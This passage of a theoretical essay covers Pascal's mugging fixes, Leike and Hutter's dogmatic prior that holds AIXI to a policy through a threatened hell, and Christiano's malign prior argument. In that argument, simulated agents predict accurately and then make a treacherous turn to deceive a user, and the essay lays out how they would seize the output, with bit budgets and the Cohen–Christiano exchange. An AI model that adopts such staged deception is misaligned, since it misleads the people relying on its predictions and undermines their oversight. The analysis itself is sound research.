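The drawback of a bounded utility function is that very large numbers of lives hardly differ in value. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 10^12). Saving 10^15 lives is then worth about 0.999, and no number of lives is worth more than 1. The agent would choose to save 10^15 lives for certain over a 99.8 per cent chance of saving 3↑↑↑3. Anyone who thinks that each additional life matters as much as the last, as Bostrom's Pascal thinks about happy days, will regard this as a mistake.

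A bound on utility also has to be low enough. If five dollars is worth a trillionth of the range of utility, the mugger only needs to convince the agent that paying raises its chance of the best possible outcome by more than one in a trillion.

Discounting, which counts later rewards for less, bounds the total reward only if the reward at each step is already bounded. The mugger could threaten to kill all 3↑↑↑↑3 people tomorrow. Discounting does limit a threat of many years of pain for one person, but it also gives less weight to ordinary concerns about the future. At a discount rate of one per cent a year, a death today counts for as much as about 23,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

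Bounding utility doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions. In one of their examples, an agent can collect a single reward at any time t, worth 1 − 1/t, so it gets 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. To rule out such cases, they require utility to be continuous, which means that any two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. When each step allows only finitely many actions and observations, every continuous utility function is bounded, so their generalisation doesn't bring back the unlimited stakes that the mugger needs.

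Programs in the Solomonoff prior can stop producing observations, and Wyeth and Hutter also examine how an agent should interpret hypotheses that do. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies when the observations stop. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending all observations. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3.

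Wyeth and Hutter propose that the agent could instead treat the silence as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst rewards the environment allows. Here the worst possible reward is 1 per step, not 0, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and the agent should prefer it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that silence usually coincides with death, but they grant that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. So even with bounded utility, how strongly a hypothesis that threatens to end everything affects the agent's decisions depends on how silence is interpreted, which the theory leaves open.

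### Making great influence improbable

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the probabilities instead. If 3↑↑↑3 people exist, only a handful of them can decide what happens to all the others, so a randomly chosen person has roughly a one in 3↑↑↑3 chance of being one of that handful. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty and develops the idea in *Pascal's Muggle*. The more people the mugger mentions, the less likely it is that the listener can affect them all, and the lower probability cancels out the higher stakes.

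Such a penalty seems to make some truths impossible to believe. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger responds to doubt by tearing open the sky. The listener had started with a probability of one in a googolplex (10 to the power of 10^100). He replies that changing his mind would take about a googol bits of evidence, more than a human brain could ever receive. Later a colleague finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The listener rejects them because they would allow humanity's descendants to create a googolplex people, which would give people alive today too much influence.

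The penalty does not cause this problem for influence on the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable galaxies could support 10^80 centuries of life and that their fate depends on the 10^11 or so humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of these humans is then about 10^-68. Overcoming this low prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second.

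Yudkowsky later noticed that it could be sensible to act on a claim even without believing it. Suppose that the mugger promises to save N people, the listener initially gives this a probability of 1/N, and the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. Seeing it raises the probability to a billion/N, so the expected benefit is a billion lives, whatever number the mugger chose. The listener should pay because of the evidence, and a mugger who only talks gains almost nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky is still uneasy about someone who hands over the money while insisting that it will almost certainly do no good. He would prefer the listener to conclude that the original probability was a mistake, but admits he has no precise rule for when to do this.

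The leverage penalty also needs to be combined with the usual penalty for complexity. If every promise to save N lives had a probability of exactly 1/N, each would be worth one life, and the sum over all N would still be infinite. Multiplying by 2^-K(N) leaves

2^-K(N) × (1/N) × N = 2^-K(N)

and these terms add up to no more than one. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because it needs a lower limit on a hypothesis's probability that a computer can always calculate from the program's text. Under the leverage penalty, the probability depends on how many people the program eventually produces.

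The Solomonoff prior already contains something like this penalty. An output rule that identifies one of a universe's N inhabitants by number needs about log₂ N bits, which divides the weight by N. But a short description such as "the first inhabitant" may pick out one of them in far fewer bits. A person with power over everyone else may be easy to describe because of that power, so the prior doesn't reliably penalise the cases that matter most.

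Readers of *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out that a mugger could threaten the listener alone with 3↑↑↑3 years of pain, which would affect only one person. But the penalty would still apply under Yudkowsky's own calculation, which counts centuries of life rather than people, because nearly all of the victim's centuries would come after the decision. Readers also made a more basic objection, that a probability should describe the world and nobody should lower it just because the utility calculation gives an unwelcome answer. Yudkowsky suggests one kind of world that would justify the penalty, a collection of universes that each have a fixed amount of reality to share among their parts, but he says he is confused about what this means and calls the whole problem "wide-open".

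*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It accepts that a penalty on large payoffs would still permit some gambles on very unlikely outcomes.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Most people probably refuse the mugger because they don't take the possibility seriously. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) argues that there may be a principled reason for this, because very small probabilities violate an unstated assumption of expected utility theory. The essay acknowledges that its method for choosing a cut-off for ignoring probabilities is still somewhat arbitrary.

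A cut-off makes the sum finite, since fewer than a trillion separate hypotheses can each have a probability above one in a trillion. But one of them can still dominate the sum. If the cut-off is one in a trillion and the agent assigns the mugger's threat a probability of two in a trillion, the threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people stays in the sum and dominates it.

The rule also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. With a cut-off of one in a billion, the agent would consider a one-in-a-million risk of fire, but it might ignore the same risk if it were divided into ten thousand different ways for the fire to start, each with a probability of one in ten billion. If a machine repeats an action a trillion times, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of a fatal accident each time, about a hundred people will die from a risk that it ignored every time.

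Applying the cut-off to the Solomonoff prior before there is any evidence would be even worse. A cut-off of one in a billion corresponds to about 30 bits, so the agent would discard a correct physical theory that takes 1,000 bits to program. The agent would have to wait until the evidence had raised the probability of good theories, and the prior doesn't specify how long that takes.

### A hell that the agent never tests

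Bounding rewards does not protect an agent against a threat that starts with a high probability. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives an example, a universal prior that keeps AIXI to a chosen course of action. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter call it the dogmatic prior because the threat of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior over environments, ξ, and any computable policy, π, such as outputting zero at every step. It then defines a new environment, ν, that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, it enters the hell, where its reward is zero forever.

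The dogmatic prior mixes the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number, such as 0.01. The mixture is still a universal prior, because it gives every computable environment a positive weight, which is all the definition requires.

While the agent obeys, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation can change the odds between them. If ε is 0.01, the probability of hell stays at 99 per cent. Suppose the policy earns an average reward of 0.2, and the agent could earn 0.9 by doing something else if there were no threat.

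| Choice | Reward if the threat is real (99%) | Reward if it is empty (1%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep following the policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do something else | 0 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

AIXI obeys because the expected value of disobedience is just under 0.01, even if disobedience could bring the maximum reward of 1. The agent keeps to the policy whenever it expects the policy to earn more than ε, so a small enough ε keeps it obedient for almost any expected reward. People who sacrificed a victim every night to make the sun rise would be in the same position, since each sunrise would be consistent both with their belief and with the sacrifices being useless.

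### Why a predictor escapes

Suppose a predictor using the dogmatic prior watches someone else act. The first time that person breaks the rule and receives anything other than hell, the predictor can rule out ν, because ν gave that outcome zero probability. The predictor doesn't need to take the risk itself. Even before this, the loss from using the prior is small. The mixture gives every sequence of observations at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ gives it, so with ε at 0.01 its total log loss is at most eight bits more than that of ξ.

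An agent's own choices, by contrast, determine which data it gets. Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, the dogmatic prior makes AIXI settle for an average reward of one third, although guessing at random would earn a half. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because when it expects π to get the next bit wrong, it loses nothing by trying the other answer. If it isn't punished, it has refuted the threat. An agent that looks further ahead obeys to protect its later rewards.

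### No best agent for every machine

These results undermined earlier hopes of what could be proved about AIXI. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could solve or learn tasks significantly faster. He based this partly on an analogy with sequence prediction, although he noted that agents have no useful bounds that depend only on the environment's complexity.

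Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. If the machines differ, Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For every computable policy, even doing nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores almost the maximum.

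They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Every program on the chosen machine begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. All scramblings are equally likely, so no action is better than any other, and every policy is optimal.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any two policies that differ, one can define an environment that rewards one forever and punishes the other once they choose different actions. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine.

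The theorems show that bad machines exist, but they don't show that an ordinary programming language is one of them. Suppose that on an ordinary machine, adding a hell for disobedience to the description of a world takes 30 more bits. The world with the hell then has about a billionth of the weight of the world without it. Since the agent can lose at most 1, the threat deters it only from experiments with an expected gain of less than about a billionth. Other hells punish obedience to the same policy, which gives the agent a reason to disobey.

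### Exploration and better machines

One remedy is to add exploration to the usual maximisation of reward, as in Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter discuss. On any universal machine, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best it could still achieve tends to zero. But an agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where nothing good is possible any more, because it is then doing as well as it still can. BayesExp must also take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

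Some actions may really lead to irreversible disaster. Suppose that two physical theories fit all the data, and an experiment could decide between them but would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the dangerous theory is, so no fixed amount of exploration can be right for every prior.

Another approach is to look for a natural universal machine that does not favour strange environments. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define one by letting machines simulate each other at random, with shorter compilers more likely, and looking for a stable distribution over machines, but he found that no such distribution exists. One could also strengthen the earlier proposal, which requires a short interpreter on a reference machine, by also requiring a short compiler in the other direction, but one would still have to choose the reference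 machine.

The requirement may not exclude much either. By their estimates, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only seven extra bits to run the reference machine's programs when ε is 0.01. The length of the compiler in the other direction depends on the complexity of the policy, and always doing nothing is a very simple policy.

Defenders of AIXI reply that any choice of machine encodes some knowledge, and that an agent that believes exploring is too dangerous is right not to explore. If the belief is false, people can correct it by giving the agent a suitable history of actions and results, for example by overriding its controls during training and making it take the action it believes is dangerous. This corrects every false threat that the trainers think to test, but it can't correct a false belief that blowing up the sun would have wonderful results, because the trainers can't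 safely test that.

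## How could agents inside a hypothesis take over its predictions?

In 2016, Paul Christiano described how simulated agents could gain influence without making threats or promises. The agents predict a user's data correctly until the programs simulating them hold most of the remaining weight, then make a false prediction when it serves their aims. Christiano calls such agents consequentialists, meaning beings that have preferences and act on them. Later writers call his account the malign prior argument.

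Suppose a team sets up a camera, conditions the Solomonoff prior on the stream of bits it records, and uses the predictions to make decisions worth a lot of money. One program that predicts the stream, which we can call the direct program, computes our universe from its initial state and reads off the camera's signal. The laws of physics may be short, but the program also has to specify how to find the Earth among the planets, the camera among the objects on Earth, and the signal among the camera's moving parts. One forum estimate puts the laws at a few hundred bits and the rest of the program at more than 10,000. A program that produced the same data another way could therefore be shorter.

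*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates this with python^10, an invented variant of the programming language Python that deletes every letter outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything in python^10 is to type exec with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacked, the shortest programs would bypass it. Similarly, the shortest program for the camera's data might compute a simpler world whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the camera sees.

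### From a short program to a false prediction

The argument begins with a short program that runs for a very long time and computes a large world governed by fixed laws. Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can compute worlds rich enough for life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. If intelligent life appears anywhere in such a world and spreads, it will eventually control most of that world. As with the evolved creators discussed earlier, the program doesn't need to describe these beings.

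The agents study their physics and discover that their whole world has a short description in some programming language. They realise that a universal prior based on this language gives their world substantial weight, so their actions can affect the predictions of anyone who uses that prior. Many of them would have a motive to exploit this, because controlling a civilisation's predictions would let them influence its decisions. Xu gives the contrived example of a user who asks which program to write and run next, where the agents could try to get the user to write one that contains them.

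To take over a hypothesis's predictions, the agents inside it have to affect what the program prints. They can't see the output rule, so they have to guess it. They can list the simple ways of reading bits out of their world and concentrate on those they can control. In a grid that started with a single live cell, for example, one simple rule would read that cell's state repeatedly. Xu also describes a rule for our own world that prints a 1 every hour from the year 2100 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and a 0 otherwise. People could send a message through this rule by moving the iron. The rule is too complicated to have much weight, so they would look for simpler ones. They could also send the same message through many channels at once.

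The inhabitants can't control the output of a rule that starts reading when their world begins, because nobody is alive yet. But a later starting time adds few bits to the program if it is a large number with a short description. The program could also wait for a particular signal that would be unlikely to occur naturally. The direct program needs a similar number of extra bits to specify when the camera starts recording. Critics dispute whether the inhabitants could learn enough about the output rule to control it, or would think it worth the effort.

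Next, the inhabitants simulate other worlds and look for people who use a universal prior to make important decisions. They pick one of these users, perhaps at random but favoring those whose decisions matter more. They work out what data that user will receive, then output it through the channels they control.

The agents' share of the weight then grows as program D's did in the earlier four-program example. The user's data eliminate the programs whose inhabitants guessed the wrong output rule or chose a different target. The programs whose inhabitants guessed correctly survive alongside the direct program. If these programs began with more weight than the direct program, they now determine the forecast.

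Eventually the team asks a question that matters to the agents, such as whether a new machine will run safely. Suppose the machine would fail, but the agents print data in which it works. If programs like this hold 99 per cent of the weight, the prior gives the machine at least a 99 per cent chance of working. Once the camera records the failure, the data rule out these programs, so the agents lose all later influence over this user in exchange for influencing one decision. AI researchers call such a change from cooperation to betrayal a treacherous turn. Christiano suspects that some agents would never betray the user and would keep predicting accurately.

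He later made the story more concrete by imagining our descendants as the agents. They learn that a Turing machine with 22 states describes all of their physics. From simulating vast numbers of civilisations, they know that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior with Turing machines. Nothing about small Turing machines seems especially deep, so they take the discovery as a clue that they may exist in the imagination of someone thinking about such a prior. They devote a tiny fraction of their resources to influencing that person, though they never find out whether it works. They run extreme high-energy experiments that might make the Turing machine print a bit, and they build giant structures and enormous numbers of cameras in case those determine the output.

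### Why a hostile plan adds no code

Program B in the earlier example needed extra bits to specify where its pattern would break. A natural objection is that any program that predicts correctly for a while and then makes false predictions must likewise be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly.

Xu answers that the program containing the agents consists of laws, a starting state and an output rule, with no instruction to start lying. The agents work out for themselves that they should predict well at first and deceive later, and they study the user's situation to choose when to switch. Their reasoning adds to the program's running time, which the prior ignores, but not to its length.

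The plan does reduce the weight if only some civilisations adopt it. A program can use random bits, so one run may produce a civilisation that tries to influence the prior while another produces one that doesn't. If one civilisation in 1,000 tries, those runs have a thousandth of the program's total weight, which is the same as making the program about 10 bits longer.

A civilisation might also decide at random whether to take part. Taking part with a probability of 1 per cent cuts the resources it expects to use to a hundredth and loses it about 7 bits. Christiano thinks a group with a large lead could easily absorb that loss. If the agents' programs start with 1,000 times the weight of the direct program, they hold 99.9 per cent of the total. Halving their probability of taking part reduces the ratio to 500 and their share to 99.8 per cent.

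Agents who plan to lie at a particular moment print the same data until that moment as agents who plan to stay honest, so no earlier data can distinguish them. If agents hold nearly all the weight and a quarter of that weight belongs to agents who lie about the machine, the prior gives the false outcome a probability of about one quarter. The danger therefore depends both on the agents' total weight and on the share held by those who want to distort the same prediction.

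A program that produces an agent doesn't need to contain a description of the data stream whose true continuation the agent wants to replace with a false one. The agent finds the stream by searching through simulated worlds. Beyond what it takes to produce the agent, the program only has to specify which stream the agent chose from all those it might have selected. This answers the objection that the agent must have a description of the true stream, and that the program must therefore include everything in the direct program plus whatever it takes to produce the agent.

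*Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists attempts by Vlad Mikulik in 2018 and a writer called interstice in 2020 to clarify the argument. According to these discussions, the argument works only if, for some data streams, it takes fewer bits to specify a world in which someone decides to predict the stream than to specify the stream's ordinary source. This might be true of streams that feed important decisions but not of most others. One can also doubt the agents' motive, since they have little reason to use resources to influence the prior if they think nobody will ever base a decision on it.

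### The anthropic update

It isn't obvious why the agents should need fewer bits than the direct program if they have to single out one camera from everything in our universe. Christiano argues that they need fewer because they don't care about most of the things a program could print. No predictor can beat the Solomonoff prior on every kind of data, but agents who want influence can ignore data that nobody uses to make decisions.

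If 1,024 data streams are equally probable under the prior and eight of them feed important decisions, a program needs 10 bits to pick out one stream by number. Agents who have studied the streams choose only among the eight, which takes 3 bits, so they have a 7-bit advantage on each stream they care about. They do badly on the other 1,016, but lose nothing they value. Christiano calls this gain the anthropic update, because the agents reason from the fact that their influence exists only where somebody is using the prior. In one discussion he supposes that one stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, which would save the agents about 50 bits.

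The general argument uses log loss. Let q be the distribution of the data streams that people feed into the prior when they make important decisions, with more weight on decisions that matter more. Suppose the agents predict according to q and a rival program predicts according to some other distribution r. If we pick a stream x from q, the agents' expected advantage is

the sum over x of q(x) × log₂(q(x)/r(x))

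This sum is never negative, and it is zero only when r equals q. So on average, the agents' programs gain weight relative to any rival as the data come in. But the average covers all important uses of the prior, so the agents may still predict a particular user's data badly. It also assumes that the agents know q.

One part of the update comes from concentrating on important decisions, and the other comes from the reference machine. The program for the agents' world may be short on one machine and very long on another. The agents have almost no influence over a user whose machine needs a long program for their world, so they can ignore that user. By working out which languages describe their own physics briefly, they learn which machines the remaining users must have.

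Xu gives rough estimates for both parts. Perhaps one world in a million to one in a billion uses a suitable machine, though Xu is unsure about this range and says only that it seems reasonable. By ignoring all the other worlds, the agents can give each of these a million to a billion times as much probability, a gain of 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in 1,000 is important enough to attract them, that adds another 10 bits, for a total of 30 to 40 bits.

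A program without any agents could be written to make the same update by searching for places where people use a universal prior to make important decisions and printing the data from one of them. Its predictions would never be turned against the user. But the program would have to specify which prior those people use, which means describing the reference machine in the program's own language. Christiano expects this to take many more bits than describing a world with life in it, because even simple interpreters are much more complicated than the simplest worlds. A program that contains agents doesn't need this description, because the agents infer the machine from their own physics.

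One forum writer initially thought this saving would disappear. Agents whose world is simple on a certain machine might care mainly about other worlds that are simple on that machine, and ours might not be one of them. They would then need as many extra bits to find our world as they had saved by knowing the machine. Christiano replied that if our world has a long description on the user's machine, the direct program needs those extra bits too. The writer agreed and calculated that the agents save about as many bits as it takes to describe the user's machine on itself, even compared with a program that has a short way of searching for important decisions.

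A review published with Xu's essay explains the advantage in terms of the bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that links a world to one observer's data. In the reviewer's story, a being with no memories wakes up among wizards who say they have summoned it to save their world. It soon learns the laws of that world. Supposing that the world is a simulation doesn't explain those laws any better, but it would explain why the being sees through its own eyes and not a village milkmaid's. Simulators who wanted to influence the being would take a special interest in its point of view, and would record what it sees in an easily read part of their own universe. The simulation hypothesis therefore needs a shorter bridge rule, and the being concludes that simulators summoned it.

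### A bit budget

Whether the agents' programs outweigh the direct program depends on the total number of bits that each requires. The agents win if

world + output rule + choice to take part + choice of target < physics + initial state + pointer to this camera

"World" means the simple laws of the agents' universe and its starting state. In the budget below, the figures for the agents' world and output rule come from Xu's estimate for the Game of Life. Taking part adds 10 bits because one in 1,000 civilisations does so. The other numbers are invented, but those for the laws and the pointer roughly match the forum estimate.

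| Direct program | Bits | Program with simulated agents | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 300 | Simple world | 112 |
| Initial state | 100 | Output rule | 16 |
| Pointer to this camera | 10,000 | Choice to take part | 10 |
| | | Choice of target | 10,100 |
| Total | 10,400 | Total | 10,238 |

The agents' programs are 162 bits shorter than the direct program, so they start with about 10^49 times its weight. The largest part of their length specifies which data stream to target. To calculate that part, suppose the agents begin with the same prior as the user, under which specifying this camera's data takes 10,400 bits. They then discard the data streams they don't care about. If the streams they keep had 2^-300 of the original weight, each becomes 2^300 times more probable, and specifying this one takes 300 fewer bits, or 10,100.

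The 10,400 bits for the camera thus appear on both sides and cancel out. What remains is a much shorter condition:

world + output rule + choice to take part < anthropic update

In the example, the left side is 138 bits and the anthropic update is 300. If the update were only 100 bits, the direct program would have a 38-bit advantage, giving it about 275 billion times the weight of the agents' programs.

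The size of the update depends on what the bits in the pointer specify. The agents don't need the bits that separate the data people use for important decisions from everything else in the universe, such as the temperatures of rocks on lifeless planets. They still need the bits that distinguish this camera from equally important cameras elsewhere. For example, if physics allows many branches of history, each branch in which people build a similar predictor may contain another target.

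Christiano prefers to estimate directly how many bits the agents need to choose a target. He thinks it should be about the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictions they want to influence, and he expects this to be fairly small. If 2^50 predictions were equally attractive, the choice would take 50 bits instead of 10,100. The agents' total would then fall to 188 bits, more than 10,000 fewer than the direct program needs. He therefore considers the contest very one-sided.

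Xu's two factors give a less clear result. Together they are worth at most 40 bits, while specifying the agents' world, output rule and choice to take part takes 138 bits in the budget. The other 98 bits would have to come from ignoring data that nobody feeds into a universal prior, and Xu gives no separate figure for this. Christiano's guess for the agents' initial share of the prior is more favourable to them. Once we set aside programs that do nothing interesting, he thinks this share could exceed one in a million or one in a billion, which corresponds to a penalty of 20 to 30 bits. With an update of 30 to 40 bits, the outcome would lie between a tie and a 20-bit lead for the agents.

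The budget also assumes that both programs predict the data equally well. Random events don't affect the comparison if both give them the same probabilities. But if the agents' simulation of our world predicts less accurately than the direct program, the extra log loss counts against them just as extra program length does. Christiano acknowledges that predicting real data well might require an exact simulation of history, which would take a great deal of computation. In that case the prior could be harmless after conditioning on enough real data.

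### How long is a program for a world with life?

Xu's estimate for the Game of Life starts with competitions in which programmers write the shortest code they can. The results range from 6 to 96 bytes depending on the language. Xu uses the 6-byte version, because agents concentrate on users whose machine makes the agents' world simple. A starting pattern that fits in an 8-by-8 square takes another 8 bytes (64 bits, one per cell). A pattern with only ten live cells can grow for ever, and one with twelve can copy itself in a variant of the game called HighLife. Xu allows 2 more bytes for an output rule that reads one cell at long intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

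These numbers are guesses. No one has shown that any pattern of this size would lead to intelligent life, and Xu doesn't claim to be an expert on the question. The conclusion is very sensitive to these numbers. If the world and output rule take 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the agents need an anthropic update of more than 8,010 bits to beat the direct program, far more than the 300 bits in the example.

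Measuring program length in the language where the Game of Life is shortest can also overstate the agents' weight. The Game of Life takes 6 bytes in that language, but a user whose machine requires 96 bytes gives those agents far less weight, because the program is 90 bytes, or 720 bits, longer. Some other world with life may have a short program on that user's machine, but its inhabitants would have their own aims, and it would need its own estimate.

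By the time someone relies on the prior for an important decision, their data will include evidence that they are using it, that the decision is important, and of which reference machine defines it. Xu guesses that all this takes at least a megabyte to specify, so every program consistent with the data must be at least a million bytes long. Specifying a world with life takes only 10 to 1,000 of those bytes, which leaves the rest for specifying a world whose inhabitants care about this particular decision. Xu admits that this reasoning may be backwards.

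Only the difference in length between the program for the agents' world and the direct program affects the odds, whether the programs are 100 bits long or 8 million. A megabyte of space therefore doesn't favor the agents' world, because the direct program has the same amount to work with.

Xu thinks the argument needs only one world whose inhabitants want to influence the user and whose program is short compared with other programs that predict equally well. Most simulated civilisations don't have to be simple or interested in us. Other versions need only ordinary simulations run by people in a universe much like ours, rather than tiny worlds like the Game of Life.

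## Could simulated agents find and control the output?

In the bit budget, a program with simulated agents needs only 16 bits for an output rule that the agents can control. Critics doubt that agents could control any such rule, because they would have to work out which part of their world the program reads, predict users who may have far more powerful computers than they do, and decide that the influence was worth the effort.

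### A tape that nobody inside can read

About five years after Christiano published his argument, Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, replied that the agents could never learn their program's output rule. The machines that define the prior calculate on work tapes, where any simulated world exists, and print their predictions on a separate output tape. The machine never reads the output tape, so nothing printed there affects the simulated world, and its inhabitants cannot discover by experiment what the machine prints.

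Knowing their own physics perfectly would not help simulated agents find the output. Cohen imagines inhabitants who have worked out everything about their machine except its output instructions. The machine has ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, and each tape uses two symbols, so it can be in 80 situations. In each situation it may print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing. That leaves 3^80 possible output rules, or about 2^127. All of them are equally probable on Cohen's prior, and the inhabitants have no evidence about which one is in use, so intelligence would not help them guess it.

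If the inhabitants assume that they exist because somebody is running their program to make predictions, they can conclude that its output has matched that person's data so far. Otherwise, the person would have discarded the program. Cohen thinks this gives them a reason to leave everything alone. Any interference could make the output stop matching the data, and a deliberate false prediction would end their world.

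Cohen also thinks the inhabitants would be wrong to concentrate on simple, conspicuous places, as Christiano had suggested. If the output came from such a place, a much simpler program could print the same bits without computing a civilisation. The inhabitants should therefore expect the output to reflect the most complicated features of their world, such as the development of their society. These features are hard to change, and if only one inhabitant in 1,000 cares about the prior, the other 999 won't allow the change. The best he could suggest for those who care was to live in the way they want any watchers to believe the world works, for example by showing that virtue is rewarded.

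The point about simple places seems weak. A cell that follows a simple pattern has a shorter program, but that program no longer prints the cell's bits once the agents write a distant camera's data there. Christiano also rejected the assumption that somebody is running the agents' world. He had in mind a user who reasons about the prior without running every program, and output rules that have not yet started to print. Agents who target those rules don't have to preserve an existing match.

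### Why the camera is a long shot too

Christiano agreed that the agents can't discover their output rule. His main reply was that the direct program has the same problem, because nobody designed the camera with an output rule in mind either. None of the 2^127 rules in Cohen's example reads a camera. If our physics were the Game of Life, a recording on a hard drive would be a pattern spread over many moving cells, and a program that reads it would need many instructions beyond those that run the game. Once we allow output rules long enough to read a camera, we must also allow all the other rules of that length, and the agents can choose among them.

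The agents could put copies of the data in a vast number of places, so that a rule which picks a place almost at random is more likely to find one. They could also write the data into a single cell, one bit per time step. Together with the high-energy experiments and giant structures described earlier, these methods cover many output rules at once. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe any plausible rule that reads a camera for which Christiano couldn't find a simpler rule that reads something the agents control. He granted that the camera comes earlier in history and has fewer other interesting things around it, but he thought both advantages were small.

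If the agents guess the output rule wrong, the user's data rule out any program that would reverse their message. Suppose the data so far are 0100 and the agents want the next bit to be 1. They send 01001 as flashes of light, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that reads the frequencies the other way round prints 10110, which conflicts with the data at the first bit, so Solomonoff induction discards it. The agents lose the weight of that output rule, but the remaining rules all print the message they intended.

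Cohen still thought the mathematics supported him. However clever you are, your average log loss when betting on an unknown quantity can't be lower than the entropy of its distribution, which measures how uncertain the quantity is. Christiano accepted the theorem but said it didn't contradict his story, because the agents bet on the most probable rules they can control, while the camera's rule is arbitrary and probably much less likely. Cohen later withdrew part of his claim, granting that if the inhabitants write a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere in their world, they make that string more likely to appear in the output, because outputs tend to have short descriptions relative to the world that produces them. He still thought this gave them very little control.

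Christiano expected the program without agents that searches for important uses of the prior to be long, because it has to describe the reference machine. Cohen replied that the program with agents has the same overhead, since a world where advanced life can evolve must also be able to support general computation. Both programs then have to single out this camera from all the important data streams, so the bits needed for that cancel, and Cohen estimated the remaining bits.

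| What the program has to specify | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents arise | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess a controllable output rule correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to betray the user | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total with agents | 96 | |
| Search program without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

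Cohen's ranges are 50 per cent intervals for what he would conclude after another hour's thought. On his best guesses, the harmless program is 66 bits shorter, so it outweighs the agents by a factor of about 10^20.

Christiano replied that the first three rows overstate the number of bits needed. One program could search many worlds for a conspicuous signal of a kind that civilisations can build, and print whatever the signal contains. He thought this would be simpler than searching for important predictions. He also noted that the two decisions account for 20 bits, which means that only one civilisation in a million tries to influence the prior. He found that surprisingly low, though "not totally indefensible".

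Cohen agreed that searching for signals would save a significant number of bits. His very preliminary view was that the two kinds of search differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits. The recorded exchange ends with him asking why Christiano thought the difference was so much larger.

Suppose the search for signals is 15 bits shorter than Cohen's harmless 30-bit program. Adding 20 bits for the two decisions brings the agents' total to 35, five bits more than the harmless program, so the agents hold about 3 per cent of the weight. But Christiano pointed out that if the civilisations that build such signals are mostly those interested in the prior, finding a signal already implies most of the decision to take part. Without the 15 bits for that decision, the agents' total falls to 20 and they hold 99.9 per cent of the weight.

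The agents' ignorance about the write-only tape lowers their weight in the prior, but it doesn't stop them from influencing the output. Christiano's comparison with the camera seems to answer Cohen's original objection. It doesn't settle whether the agents outweigh a program that makes the same search without them, and the guesses about that are too rough to decide it.

### Can a computable world influence an uncomputable prior?

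In 2024, a forum writer called nostalgebraist raised a different problem. The agents are supposed to simulate other worlds and look for people who use the Solomonoff prior. No program can compute the prior, so any user the agents can simulate must be relying on an approximation. The agents can reason about that approximation, but nothing guarantees that their actions affect it. Their actions do affect the exact prior, but the agents can't work out which effects they would like.

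A practical approximation would probably give the simulated agents little weight. People who need an answer can't wait for every program to finish, so they would favour programs that run quickly. The agents' program has to compute billions of years of galaxies before it prints anything useful. Another forum writer considered a user who runs each program for a limited time. If the agents' program hasn't finished by then, it contributes nothing, so it can matter only to a user whose computers are powerful enough to run the agents' whole universe.

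A user that powerful also makes the output harder to control. If the agents simulate the user, and the user's predictor runs the agents' world, then the simulation contains a copy of the agents running their own simulation. Each copy runs more slowly than the one that contains it, because the computer also has to simulate irrelevant stars and programs. By the time the agents see their copies do something that the predictor reads, they will have done the same thing themselves long before. They might guess that the predictor will use the same output rule again. But to choose a useful message, they would have to forecast the user's distant future without simulating it.

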